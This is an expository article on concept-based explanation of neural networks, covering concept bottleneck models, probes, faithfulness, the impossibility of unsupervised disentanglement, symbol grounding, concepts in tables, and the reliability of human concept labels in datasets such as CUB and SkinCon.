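# Human-defined concepts in the explanation of neural networks

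## What is a symbolic concept, and what does it explain about a network?

A symbolic concept, or "concept" for short, is an attribute that people have already defined and named, such as the colour of a wing, the shape of a beak or a bone spur on an x-ray. Concept-based explanation describes how a neural network behaves using these concepts. It is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the research field that tries to account for the decisions of machine-learning models. A network's inputs and outputs are numbers, so someone has to work out how those numbers correspond to the concepts.

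### From a photograph to a species

Bird identification is the usual example, because birders reason in such attributes and a large labelled collection exists. The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on it using the Inception-v3 network, which took each photograph as 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a photograph's raw features are 268,203 numbers. No single number corresponds to "beak". A high red value at one pixel may come from a cardinal's wing or from a berry behind it, and if the bird moves, its wing appears in different pixels.

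The network then does arithmetic in layers. A unit in the first layer multiplies some of the pixel values by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum (often one that turns negative numbers into zero). The result is the unit's activation. A layer's activations form a vector, a long list of numbers. The next layer processes this vector in the same way, and so on until the last layer gives one score per species. The network's answer is the species with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through the photographs so that the right species scores higher.

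In ordinary training, the network receives only the pixels and the species name, so any activations that come to track "red wing" are a by-product. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) found such by-products by training simple classifiers on the activations of image networks. The classifiers could pick out colours at any depth, but they picked out objects and people more easily in the later layers.

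The most familiar way of explaining such a network does not use this. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, records how much each pixel mattered to the score of the chosen species. In the simplest version, this is how much the score would change if the pixel changed a little. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show a map for a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The bright area is the head, in particular the black eye and a red stripe. We cannot tell from the map whether the stripe's redness, its shape, or both mattered, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Their maps also marked the head or upper body of almost every bird, whatever the species. When they separated the contributions of different channels (groups of units inside the network),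 they found that the most relevant feature for this photograph was the dotted texture of the plumage, whereas someone who had only the map would probably have guessed something on the head.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the general problem as a difference between "where" and "what". An attribution map marks a region, but people have to guess which kind of feature in that region the model used.

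Kim and colleagues tested how well people can guess from saliency maps what a network relied on. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. In one version of the data the caption always named the object, and in others it was often a random word. They then removed the captions to determine, at least approximately, whether each network had relied on the object or on the text. Fifty people looked at saliency maps from two of these networks and rated how much the object and the caption had mattered. They correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where chance gives 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

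This experiment was small and used two kinds of map and artificial pictures. Still, the result is worse than the where-and-what argument suggests, since the caption was in a separate place at the bottom of the picture and the question was largely about location. Larger experiments give more mixed results. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested attribution maps on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that the benefit varied widely between scenarios. They too conclude that people need a different kind of information alongside the maps, and concepts are one candidate.

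### What counts as a symbolic concept

*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), defines a symbolic concept as a "human-defined attribute or abstraction". A person chooses it before the analysis begins, and its meaning does not depend on the network. The survey distinguishes it from three other things that researchers call concepts.

An unsupervised concept basis is a cluster of similar examples that an algorithm finds in the network's activations without any labels. A bird classifier might yield a cluster of green birds, and a person has to look at the cluster afterwards and decide what, if anything, to call it. A prototype is a training image, or part of one, that the network stores in its weights and compares with each new image. The hooked beak of one parrot could serve as a prototype for parrots. Textual concepts are phrases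 taken from a description of a class, such as "a bird with bright feathers". A language model usually writes the description, and a second model turns each phrase into a vector so that software can compare it with images. These phrases read just like symbolic concepts, but a machine proposed them and no person has checked which images they fit.

An appendix to the survey gives a more formal definition from mathematics. A set of objects and a set of attributes form a concept if the attributes are exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects are exactly those that have all the attributes. Clusters, prototypes and phrases all fit this definition as well as "beak" does, so it does little to distinguish them. It is more useful to distinguish them by who fixed their meaning and when.

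Other papers define concepts differently. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, take a concept to be, by default, a notion that natural language can describe. They list the kinds that image researchers have tried: properties of a whole scene ("sunny"), qualities of the image (contrast), objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. They also attribute a narrower definition to Poeta and colleagues, in which concepts are features "important for the model's decision-making process". That definition is best avoided, because an analysis should find out whether the network depends on "curved beak", and the definition would settle this in advance. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, instead use the term for sparse interactions between input variables, as when the words "green" and "hand"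 push a model's output towards "beginner" only if both are present.

Four cases show how much the survey's definition lets in.

"Beak" easily qualifies as a symbolic concept because it is a visible part and people agree on where it is. But a good concept can still explain very little. Every bird has a beak, so in a task with only birds, its presence cannot separate one species from another. The concept "hooked beak" is more useful for this task because only some species have one.

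"Striped" is a texture and has no fixed place or outline. Kim and colleagues define it by example, with a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures for contrast. This works, but the definition then depends partly on which pictures someone chose, and a faint pinstripe may or may not count as striped as a result.

"CEO" is a human-defined abstraction, but it refers to a social role, and nothing in a photograph makes a person a chief executive. Kim and colleagues used a set of CEO pictures to find the matching direction in a network's activations, then sorted pictures of stripes by how well they fitted it. The top three were pinstripes, which the researchers connect with the suits and ties that a CEO may wear. The direction captured something real about the CEO pictures, but "dressed like the people in this set" would have been a more accurate name for it.

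"Looks healthy", applied to a bird, is also a symbolic concept, since a person can define and name it. But it is a judgement, and two veterinarians may disagree about the same photograph. If the network's task is to find sick birds, the concept is also nearly the same as the answer, so explaining "sick" by "does not look healthy" explains very little.

So the definition requires only that a concept have a human meaning. A concept can qualify even if people apply the word inconsistently, the picture doesn't contain the evidence for it, or it isn't useful for the task.

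### Three forms of explanation

Given a concept, what does an explanation look like? Poeta and colleagues distinguish three forms.

A class-concept relationship links a concept to one of the network's output classes. It may be a number, such as the importance of "striped" for "zebra", or a logical rule. The survey quotes a rule for the black-footed albatross: the bill is hooked, the size is medium and the throat is not white. The survey's own illustration, "Beak → Parrot", can't be taken literally, because other birds have beaks too. Of the three forms, this one comes closest to what people usually want when they ask why a network gave a particular answer.

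A node-concept association ties a concept to a unit inside the network. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the best-known method, Network Dissection. It takes pictures in which people have outlined a concept, such as the head, marks the area where a unit is most active, and measures how much the two areas overlap. If they overlap enough, the unit counts as a head detector. Later work found that a weighted combination of units often matches a concept better than any single unit, so a concept may have to be tied to a whole layer. Either kind of association shows where a concept is in the network, but not whether the species score depends on it.

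A concept visualization highlights the parts of an image that best represent a concept. For a symbolic concept, it looks much like an ordinary saliency map, but for "curved beak" rather than "parrot". It also helps people check the concept's name. If the bright pixels for "curved beak" lie on the wing, something is wrong with the name. Visualizations matter more for clusters and prototypes, which come without names, so people can only learn what they are by looking.

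### Two routes, and a notation for them

Koh and colleagues supply a notation that suits the whole subject. Write x for the input, here the pixel values, and y for the correct answer, the species. Write c for the concepts, a list of k values that people have recorded for the example; in the bird experiments k is 112, each value being yes or no. A concept predictor g turns the input into concept scores, and an answer predictor f turns concept scores into an answer. A hat marks what the model computes, as opposed to what is true or what people recorded:

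ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

Task accuracy is how often ŷ matches y. Concept accuracy is how often the scores ĉ agree with the labels c.

A concept bottleneck model is a network built to fit this formula and trained through concepts. In the bird model, g computes 112 concept scores from the photograph, and f receives only those scores. Because f is a single linear layer, each species score is a weighted sum of concept scores, and anyone can read the weights. A user can also change a concept score and have f recompute the answer. Koh and colleagues, for example, open their paper by asking whether a model would still predict severe arthritis if it had found no bone spur in the x-ray. This approach requires training the network this way from the start, or at least rebuilding part of it, with concept labels.

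Post-hoc analysis studies an existing network without changing it. The analyst shows the network examples with and without the concept, records the activations, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The direction that separates them is a concept activation vector. Here g consists of the network's own layers up to some depth, with the probe on top. It still produces ĉ, but the network does not use ĉ to predict the species, so the formula's f is missing. Lee, Lanza and Wermter report the common concern that the probe, because it is trained separately, may detect a correlation between activations and concept that the network never uses. However, the network keeps its accuracy, and the method works on models that nobody can or wants to retrain.

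### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model's decision depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their worst case, a judge trusts a plausible but unfaithful explanation of why a model rated a defendant likely to reoffend.

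They also describe an imaginary system that shows why user studies cannot replace a test of faithfulness. The system classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and their own decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents how the system reached its answer. Similarly, the 52% result for saliency maps measures what people took from the maps. That is a good reason to want something clearer, but it does not by itself prove the maps wrong about the network.

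A model can have perfect concept accuracy and still give a plausible but unfaithful explanation. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) raises the possibility that a model predicts "curved beak" from cues to the species elsewhere in the image. If it does, and the species always has a curved beak, the score will agree with the label on every photograph, and a birder will accept "it has a curved beak" as a reason for the answer. But the score would stay the same if someone painted over the beak, so the explanation is unfaithful, at least if "curved beak" means the beak. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model that learns spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy if the test photographs contain the same correlations.

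An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a model gives a branch a high "long neck" score and therefore classifies the image as a heron, an explanation that cites this score is faithful, even though the score is wrong and any birder would find the explanation absurd. Such an explanation is more useful for finding errors than one that is plausible but unfaithful.

The literature uses the word "faithfulness" inconsistently. Poeta and colleagues include a metric by that name that measures how well a set of concept scores predicts the correct task label. That is closer to completeness, the degree to which the concepts suffice to determine the right answer. Concepts can predict the correct label very well even when the network reaches its answer in some other way.

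Jacovi and Goldberg reasonably argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation is much shorter than the computation it summarises, so it loses information, and someone will find an input on which any given method fails. Users need to know how far to trust an explanation, for which models and on which inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for the same tests whether an explanation comes from post-hoc analysis or from a model whose builders call it inherently interpretable, since they treat that label as a claim that needs proof.

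## Why can a concept not be read off pixels or table columns without labels?

Concept bottleneck models and probes both learn from concept labels, which record whether, or to what degree, a concept is present in an example. For "red wing", someone has to look at many birds and write down which of them have one. Poeta and colleagues explain that people define symbolic concepts in advance, so a method generally needs extra data in which people have marked them, particularly when the raw features are pixels. But labelling is slow, and networks learn a great deal from unlabelled data, so it is reasonable to ask whether a good enough algorithm could find "red wing" by itself.

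### A concept as a way of sorting

A concept divides examples into those that have it and those that don't. Ten photographs can be sorted into two piles, "yes" and "no", in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a thousand photographs in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. "Red wing" is one of these sortings and "taken in the morning" is another, but most have no name. The pixel values are the same whichever sorting a person has in mind, so no one can tell from them alone which one it is.

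Labelling one photograph rules out half of the ways to sort the photographs into two piles, because half of them put that photograph in the wrong pile. The label alone doesn't determine where any other photograph belongs. To use labelled birds to classify new ones, a network also has to treat similar pictures alike, and its design and training determine which pictures count as similar.

The examples of some categories fall into natural clumps, which an algorithm could find without labels. But "red wing" has no clear boundary, because wings shade gradually from red into orange, and it includes species that otherwise look quite different. An algorithm that groups bird photographs by overall resemblance might well separate water backgrounds from forest backgrounds before it separates any wings.

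### Two factors and a rotation

The problem remains even if the data are perfectly tidy. Suppose that birds vary in only two ways, size (s) and hue (h), where hue runs from yellow to red. Measure both so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and suppose that each follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution independently of the other. The probability density of a bird with size s and hue h is then

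p(s, h) = (1/2π) · exp(−(s² + h²)/2)

Now describe the same birds with two other numbers, which come from turning the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (s + h)/√2, v = (h − s)/√2

The rotation keeps the sum of squares the same, so u² + v² = s² + h², and it leaves areas unchanged. The density of u and v therefore has the same formula as the density of s and h, which means u and v are also independent Gaussians with the same average and spread.

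But u and v do not match the words "size" and "hue". A bird with size 1 and hue 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0. A bird of the same size with hue −1 has u = 0 and v = −1.41. The birds differ only in hue, but both u and v change.

An algorithm given only photographs has no basis for choosing between the two descriptions. A program G could draw a bird from its size s and hue h. A second program could take u and v, convert them to s = (u − v)/√2 and h = (u + v)/√2, and draw the same bird. Both programs produce the same photographs equally often, so any average, correlation or cluster computed from the photographs will be the same too, and more photographs would not help.

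Labels make it possible to find the concept quickly. A bird is larger than average when s is above 0, that is, when u is greater than v. If a person marks some birds as "large" and others as "not large", the two groups lie on either side of the line u = v, and a simple classifier can find that line. A probe does the same with a network's activations. A network that has learned u and v therefore contains all the information about size, and the labels are needed only to identify which direction corresponds to the word "large".

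### The general theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the difficulty extends beyond Gaussians. In a disentangled representation, each number follows a single factor of variation, so changing the bird's hue changes only one number. Learning is unsupervised if the algorithm receives only the examples x, with no labels.

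Their theorem concerns d factors z₁, …, z_d, where d is at least 2. It assumes that the factors have a density and are independent, so that p(z) is the product of the separate densities p(zᵢ). Under these assumptions there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that have two properties:

- f(z) has the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, every component of f(z) changes when any single zⱼ changes (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j).

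The second property means that z and f(z) are completely entangled. One way to build such a function is to stretch each factor separately until it is Gaussian, apply a rotation that mixes all the factors, and then undo the stretching. This works for uniformly distributed factors, for example, even though applying such a rotation to them directly would change their distribution.

Suppose a method has found a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the underlying factors z. The same distribution of examples could also have come from different factors, f(z), and the representation is completely entangled with respect to those. Since the method has only the examples, it cannot determine which factors are the true ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this holds even with infinite data, where a supervised method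 as simple as comparing each example with its nearest labelled neighbours would eventually get the right answer.

The theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible way of generating data, and the real world may be more orderly than that. A program that favours simple drawing rules might well pick size and hue over u and v, because size moves outlines and hue changes colours. Locatello and colleagues call such built-in preferences inductive biases, and accept that they could make unsupervised learning work in practice if they match how the data arose. For symbolic concepts, the preferences would also have to match how people use words, which the theorem doesn't cover. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for birds, since size and colour both depend on the species. The researchers expect a similar result without it, but they did not prove one.

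They then tested whether the usual preferences are good enough. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of artificial or carefully staged pictures, such as simple shapes and toy-like cars, for which they knew the true factors. All the models were variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a few numbers (ten in this study) and are trained to rebuild the picture from them. The six training methods differed in how they pushed these numbers to be independent. On average, the choice of method accounted for 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength of the push together accounted for 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest.

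Some of the models separated the factors fairly well, but the researchers could not identify them without labels. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructed its images, were of little use. Settings that had done well on one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on another dataset in 59.3% of trials when the measure of success stayed the same, and in 54.9% when the measure changed too. These are older methods tested on simple images, and later ones may well do better, but showing this will also require labels.

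It also isn't clear that disentangling the factors first would save much labelling. Locatello and colleagues compared how well a classifier recovered the true factors when trained on 100 labelled examples and on 10,000, and found that more disentangled models did not reliably need fewer labelled examples. They advise caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled.

### Weaker kinds of supervision

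Locatello and colleagues name several weaker kinds of information as promising alternatives to full concept labels: examples that come in groups, examples in time order (as in a video), and the chance to interact with the object in the picture.

The two-factor case shows why groups help. Suppose a birder photographs each bird in spring and again in autumn, and its hue changes with the new plumage while its size stays the same. If the hue changes by d, u and v both change by d/√2. The two photographs of each bird therefore differ along the same line, which is the hue axis. This requires no hue labels, but the birder has to know that both photographs show the same bird.

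This identifies a direction but does not name it. An algorithm could find that one direction changes with the season and another doesn't, but a person would still have to look at some birds to decide that "hue" is the right word. Labels for "red wing" provide both the direction and its name.

Species names are another form of supervision. Colours and shapes that differ between species help a network tell birds apart, so training can lead the network to represent them. This is presumably why Kim and colleagues could find colours and objects in the activations of ordinary image classifiers. Their finding is consistent with the theorem, which means only that nobody can count on a network representing a particular concept, and checking whether it does takes labelled examples.

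### The symbol grounding problem

Philosophers and psychologists asked an older version of this question about symbols. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except through the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unknown string of characters with other unknown strings, so the learner never finds out which string refers to a horse or a stripe.

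Camera images alone are not enough to identify what they show. Harnad distinguished discrimination, the ability to judge whether two inputs are the same or different, from identification, the ability to name an input. Stored copies of what the eye receives, which he called icons, are enough for discrimination but not for identification, because the icons of horses "blend continuously" into those of mules and donkeys, and there are too many possible categories to choose from. Identifying horses requires a detector for the features that separate them from whatever people might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from icons paired with "feedback indicating their names", which would now be called a labelled dataset.

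He also saw that not every concept needs its own examples. Once "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, "zebra" can be defined as "horse" and "stripes" together, and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from this description. For a labelling project this is good news: people can label the elementary concepts and write rules for the combinations, at least where the combination really is that simple. (A horse in a striped blanket would pass as a zebra.)

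A well-known reply is that this only moves the problem. Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the symbol grounding problem*, reviewed eight proposed solutions and concluded that all of them tacitly presuppose meaning. They required "zero semantic commitment", which means that a system may neither start with built-in meanings nor receive them from someone who already has them. Feedback about names does not meet this requirement, since whoever gives it already knows what a horse is. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, answered that no system could meet it, because using a symbol rightly or wrongly requires a standard of success that must be either innate or supplied from outside.

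The reply does little to weaken concept-based explanation, which aims to describe a network in words that people already understand, so the meaning is supposed to come from outside the network. Harnad noted that his problem strictly concerns models of the mind and that a machine can be useful without intrinsic meaning. He also thought that neural networks were not subject to the problem, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that networks computing with vectors face an analogous one, although they think some language models can overcome it.

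By one count, the literature contains five notions of grounding. Work on concepts needs only a modest one, under which a concept score is grounded if it responds to the evidence a person would look at, such as the wing for "red wing". This standard does not require the network to understand anything.

### Tables

Concepts are often easier to identify in tables than in pictures. A column headed "age" is already a symbolic concept, because people chose its name, its unit and how to measure it. If a model relies on age, we can state that directly in an explanation without anyone having to label anything.

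Other concepts are patterns over several columns. *CAT* (2024), which uses diabetes diagnosis as an example, observes that people tend to group low-level features into broader concepts when they explain a decision. A hospital table may have no column for kidney failure, for instance, but it may have the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. Doctors use a standard formula to estimate from these how much blood the kidneys filter, and a result that stays below a certain threshold counts as kidney failure. A programmer can therefore compute the concept for every patient if the table covers a long enough period to rule out a temporary injury.

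In this case, people supplied the concept as a rule instead of labelling the patients one by one. *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pendyala and Choi, 2022) uses such rules to extend the method of Kim and colleagues from images to tables. It defines each concept as a condition on the columns that is true or false for each row, which sorts the rows into examples and counterexamples. This does not work for pixels, because no one knows how to write a rule for "red wing" in terms of 268,203 colour values.

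Frailty is harder to read off a table than kidney failure. Doctors have more than one definition of it, and a common one relies on signs such as weak grip and slow walking, which many hospital tables do not record. Someone then has to judge patients individually, and those judgments can be used to train a model to detect a pattern in the columns that do exist. Even when columns have clear names, those names aren't always the concepts people want to use. A table of gene activity may have thousands of named columns, but a biologist would still rather talk about types of cell.

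Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues (2023) designed *TabCBM*, a concept bottleneck model for tables, to build concepts of this kind automatically. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes a TabCBM concept as a non-linear function of a group of correlated columns. For kidney function, the group might be creatinine and a few other blood values, which the function turns into a concept score.

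A model can learn concepts with labels for some of them or with none. A label gives a concept score a target, so the score for "kidney failure" should be high for patients whom a doctor marked as having it. Without labels, the model has to learn from the table and the correct answers which columns belong together and how to combine them. The resulting score has no name, but a person can see which columns it uses, and a score that depends on creatinine, urea and potassium suggests the kidneys. This is an advantage over pictures, where the person would see a list of pixels. But the same columns can change with dehydration or a new drug, so the name remains a guess until someone checks it against patients with a known diagnosis.

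In tests on synthetic and real tables, TabCBM predicted about as well as leading methods or better. It recovered concepts the researchers already knew about, and it found important ones in synthetic data modelled on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Experts could also improve the model's answer by correcting a wrong concept score.

These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem. TabCBM learns from the correct answers, so it isn't unsupervised in the strict sense, and it assumes that each concept involves a limited group of related columns. This inductive bias is sensible for tables, since a rotation like the one from size and hue to u and v would mix largely unrelated columns. Showing that TabCBM recovers known concepts still required a record of those concepts, and a new hospital table without any labels would provide nothing to compare TabCBM's scores with.

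Newer work on tables mostly names the concepts after training. *XNNTab* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) trains a network, uses a second network to break its internal representation into simpler features, and then assigns human concepts to those features. It reports better predictions than standard interpretable models and about the same performance as networks that offer no explanation. For large networks pretrained on many tables, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) finds that tools for exploring what the networks represent are still limited, and offers an interactive one.

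### What labels leave open

Labels narrow down the possible sortings, but they may not narrow them down to one. Suppose that people have labelled 1,000 birds for "red wing", without any mistakes, and that the birds also differ in whether they have a forked tail:

| | Forked tail | No forked tail |
|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 475 | 25 |
| No red wing | 25 | 475 |

The two attributes agree in 950 of the 1,000 birds, so a detector that responds only to tails will be 95% accurate on "red wing". Collecting 10,000 more birds with the same mixture would not change that accuracy. If the attributes agreed in every bird, the labels could not distinguish a wing detector from a tail detector, which would be much like having no labels.

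Here, 50 birds do distinguish the two. A perfect wing detector would score 100% if the wing were visible in every picture. But suppose the wing is hidden in 200 of the 1,000 pictures, spread evenly over the table, and the labels are still correct because the labeller knew the birds. A detector that uses only wings gets the other 800 right and has to guess on these 200, for a total of about 900. A detector that uses the tail when the wing is hidden gets 190 of the 200 right, for a total of 990. Training for accuracy therefore favours the second detector, even though its score for "red wing" sometimes depends on a tail.

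*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a bottleneck model that reported "long legs" for a bird that did not have them, and suggests that the model may have learned to associate long legs with water. The example is a single picture. Testing the explanation would require photographs of long-legged birds on dry land and short-legged birds in water.

The same remedy applies to the 1,000 birds. On the 50 whose wing and tail disagree, a wing detector is right whenever the wing is visible, while a tail detector is always wrong. Averaged over all 1,000, that difference shrinks to a few percentage points, so it makes sense to report accuracy on the 50 separately and to look for more birds like them.

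## How reliable are the labels that people supply?

The 1,000 birds in the last example had perfect labels, which no real collection has. Label accuracy depends mostly on who did the labelling and what they could see in the picture. Four collections show how much it varies.

| Collection | Images | Concepts | Who supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 photographs of birds | 312 | Crowd workers, one per photograph |
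| Osteoarthritis Initiative | 36,369 knee x-rays | 18, of which concept models use 10 | Radiologists |
| SkinCon | 3,886 photographs of skin disease | 48 | One dermatologist |
| Broden | 63,305 | 1,197 | Several older labelled collections |

### Who did the labelling

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes how the attribute labels for CUB were collected from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and bill shape. Workers marked the attributes they saw and, for each group, whether they were guessing, probably right or definitely right. Wah and colleagues report that multiple workers filtered the images and annotations, but each attribute label still came from a single worker. Koh and colleagues point out that these workers were not experts on birds.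 One worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous, a reddish brown.

At twenty-eight judgments per photograph, labelling the whole collection takes about 330,000 judgments. If each took ten seconds, the work would take more than 900 hours. It would cost roughly $9,000 at $10 an hour, the rate that Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers for a similar task in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*. A second opinion on every photograph would double the cost, and specialists charge far more. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, see the cost of human labelling as the reason methods that need concept labels are hard to scale up.

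Radiologists labelled the knee x-rays, and they took more care over some labels than others. The Osteoarthritis Initiative followed people who had arthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it, and Koh and colleagues used data on 4,172 of them from up to five visits. Two expert readers graded the overall severity of each x-ray from 0 to 4, which is the grade a model has to predict. A third reader settled the important disagreements, such as whether a grade was below 2. Two readers also judged how far the joint space had narrowed, but a single reader recorded each of the other findings, such as bone spurs and hardened bone.

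The knee labels are also incomplete. Apart from joint space narrowing, the project assessed these findings only in patients who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Researchers filled in zero for everyone else, so "no bone spur" can mean that a radiologist found none or that nobody looked. The findings therefore could not separate most grade 0 x-rays from grade 1 x-rays, and Koh and colleagues merged the two grades.

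Of the four vocabularies, SkinCon's has the strongest basis in expert knowledge. Dermatologists already describe skin with standard terms such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer". Two dermatologists chose 48 of these terms for *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) before looking at the images, and one dermatologist with six years of experience then labelled every image.

SkinCon reports two checks of its labels. First, a board-certified dermatologist looked at 323 images together with their existing labels and accepted 1,056 of the 1,082 labels, or 97.6%. This check could catch wrong labels but not missing ones, and it is easier to agree with a label than to come up with it independently. Two dermatologists then labelled 956 images from scratch and agreed with SkinCon 94% of the time. If that figure counts all 48 terms for every image, it is weaker evidence than it seems. The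 images in the first check had about 3.3 terms each, and at that rate a person who ticked nothing would have agreed about 93% of the time.

Daneshjou and colleagues describe Broden, the collection used in Network Dissection, as a combination of several densely labelled datasets, with concepts that range from scenes and objects to textures and colours. Combining existing datasets saves labelling work, but it carries over the errors of each source, and different labelling teams may have applied a word such as "wood" differently.

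### The majority vote on CUB

Koh and colleagues found the individual bird labels too noisy and did not train on them directly. They processed them in three steps:

1. For each species and each attribute, they counted the photographs in which workers had marked the attribute as present.
2. If this was more than half of the species' photographs, they labelled all of its photographs "present". Otherwise they labelled all of them "absent".
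3. They dropped every attribute that was now present in fewer than ten species. This left 112 of the 312.

The vote removes random mistakes very well. A species has about 59 photographs, so if each worker were wrong one time in five, independently of the others, the majority would almost never be wrong. The vote works less well when the disagreement has a pattern. If 45% of workers call a species' belly red and 40% call it rufous, neither colour gets more than half of the votes, and the species is given neither label. Differences between the sexes can also lead to wrong labels. Male red-winged blackbirds are black and females are streaky brown, so if most of the photographs show males, every female gets the label "black wing". Koh and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions but consider the approximation mostly true for these birds.

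After the vote, the labels amount to a table with 200 rows, one per species, and 112 columns. Write T(y) for the row of species y. The labels of a photograph are then

c = T(y)

whatever the photograph shows. A model that recognises the species and has learned the table can output ĉ = T(ŷ), and whenever ŷ = y, all 112 concept scores are right. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* concludes that a model could reach 100% concept accuracy in this way without using any evidence for the individual concepts.

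This shortcut does not work for the knee x-rays, because their labels are instance-level. Two knees with the same grade can have different findings, so a model cannot determine the findings from the grade alone.

### Where the two kinds of bird label disagree

The CUB audit compared the class-level labels with the workers' original labels for every pair of a photograph and a concept. The two labels match in about 82% of pairs. Guessing by workers seems to explain little of the mismatch, because agreement rose only to about 84% when the researchers kept only the labels that workers were definitely sure of, about 55% of the pairs. Many of the matches are easy to achieve, since most concepts are absent from most birds.

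The audit gives three causes. First, the photograph often does not show the part. If long grass hides a bird's legs, a worker may mark no leg colour, while the class-level label still assigns one. Details of wings and tails are hidden particularly often, and their labels agree less than those for overall colour and size. Second, the vote overrides what workers correctly saw in females, young birds and other minorities. Third, workers made mistakes, such as labelling the body and tail of a bird when only its head was in the picture.

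In 64–65% of the disagreements, the worker marked the concept as present but the class-level label is "absent". Hidden parts should produce the opposite pattern, in which the worker marks the concept as absent but the class-level label is "present". So the vote and the workers' mistaken marks probably account for more of the disagreement than visibility does, although the audit stresses visibility.

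The audit also argues that a model that followed the evidence in each photograph would match the class-level labels only about 82% of the time, so a much higher concept accuracy has to come from recognising the species. Koh and colleagues' models reach about 97%, which makes the argument plausible. But 82% isn't an exact limit, because such a model would also match the class-level label wherever that label was right and the worker was wrong. Nobody knows how many of the disagreements were the worker's mistake, because only one worker labelled each photograph.

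### How much the per-image labels reveal about the species

The audit next asked how well the concepts alone can identify a bird. It trained classifiers on the 112 labels that workers had recorded for each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best of them, a small neural network, named the right species for 37.5% of the test birds. Guessing would give 0.5%, and widely used concept models reach more than 70% from the photographs. A linear model and a set of decision trees did slightly worse, so the type of classifier made little difference. Keeping only the most certain labels made the results worse, because too little information was left. (Class-level labels would have been no use for this test, since every species has its own row in the table and a classifier could simply look it up.)

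A model could exceed 37.5% using only the concepts, for two reasons that the audit gives. First, the labels contain errors, and a model that works from the photograph may detect a wing bar that the worker missed. Second, the labels are only yes or no, whereas a photograph shows how curved a bill is, and a concept score between 0 and 1 can legitimately reflect that degree. A classifier might also learn more from noisy labels if it had more than the roughly 24 photographs per species in the standard training set.

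The audit therefore treats 37.5% as the centre of a reference range with no exact limits. An accuracy far above it is a reason to investigate where the extra information comes from. The audit does this with separate leakage and occlusion tests.

### When the labeller is unsure

The workers who labelled CUB could express doubt only by choosing a word. Collins and colleagues point out that "probably" is ambiguous because it does not correspond to any fixed probability and because it applies to a whole group of attributes. A worker who chose "probably" for bill shape may have ruled out "rounded" completely and hesitated only between "dagger" and "pointed".

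To record doubt in more detail, the researchers asked 89 online workers to label two photographs each. The workers selected every attribute they found plausible and dragged a bar to give each one a probability. Each photograph had 28 groups of attributes, so the workers gave 4,984 answers in total, which the researchers released as CUB-S. About half of the photographs were ones that several concept models had got wrong, so the set is harder than CUB as a whole.

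A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. Most of the workers were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very badly calibrated. The overall figure overstates their calibration, because they could correctly give 0% to rare colours such as purple. They tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. They also rarely chose "buff", a pale yellowish brown, even when it was right, perhaps because most people don't use that word for a colour.

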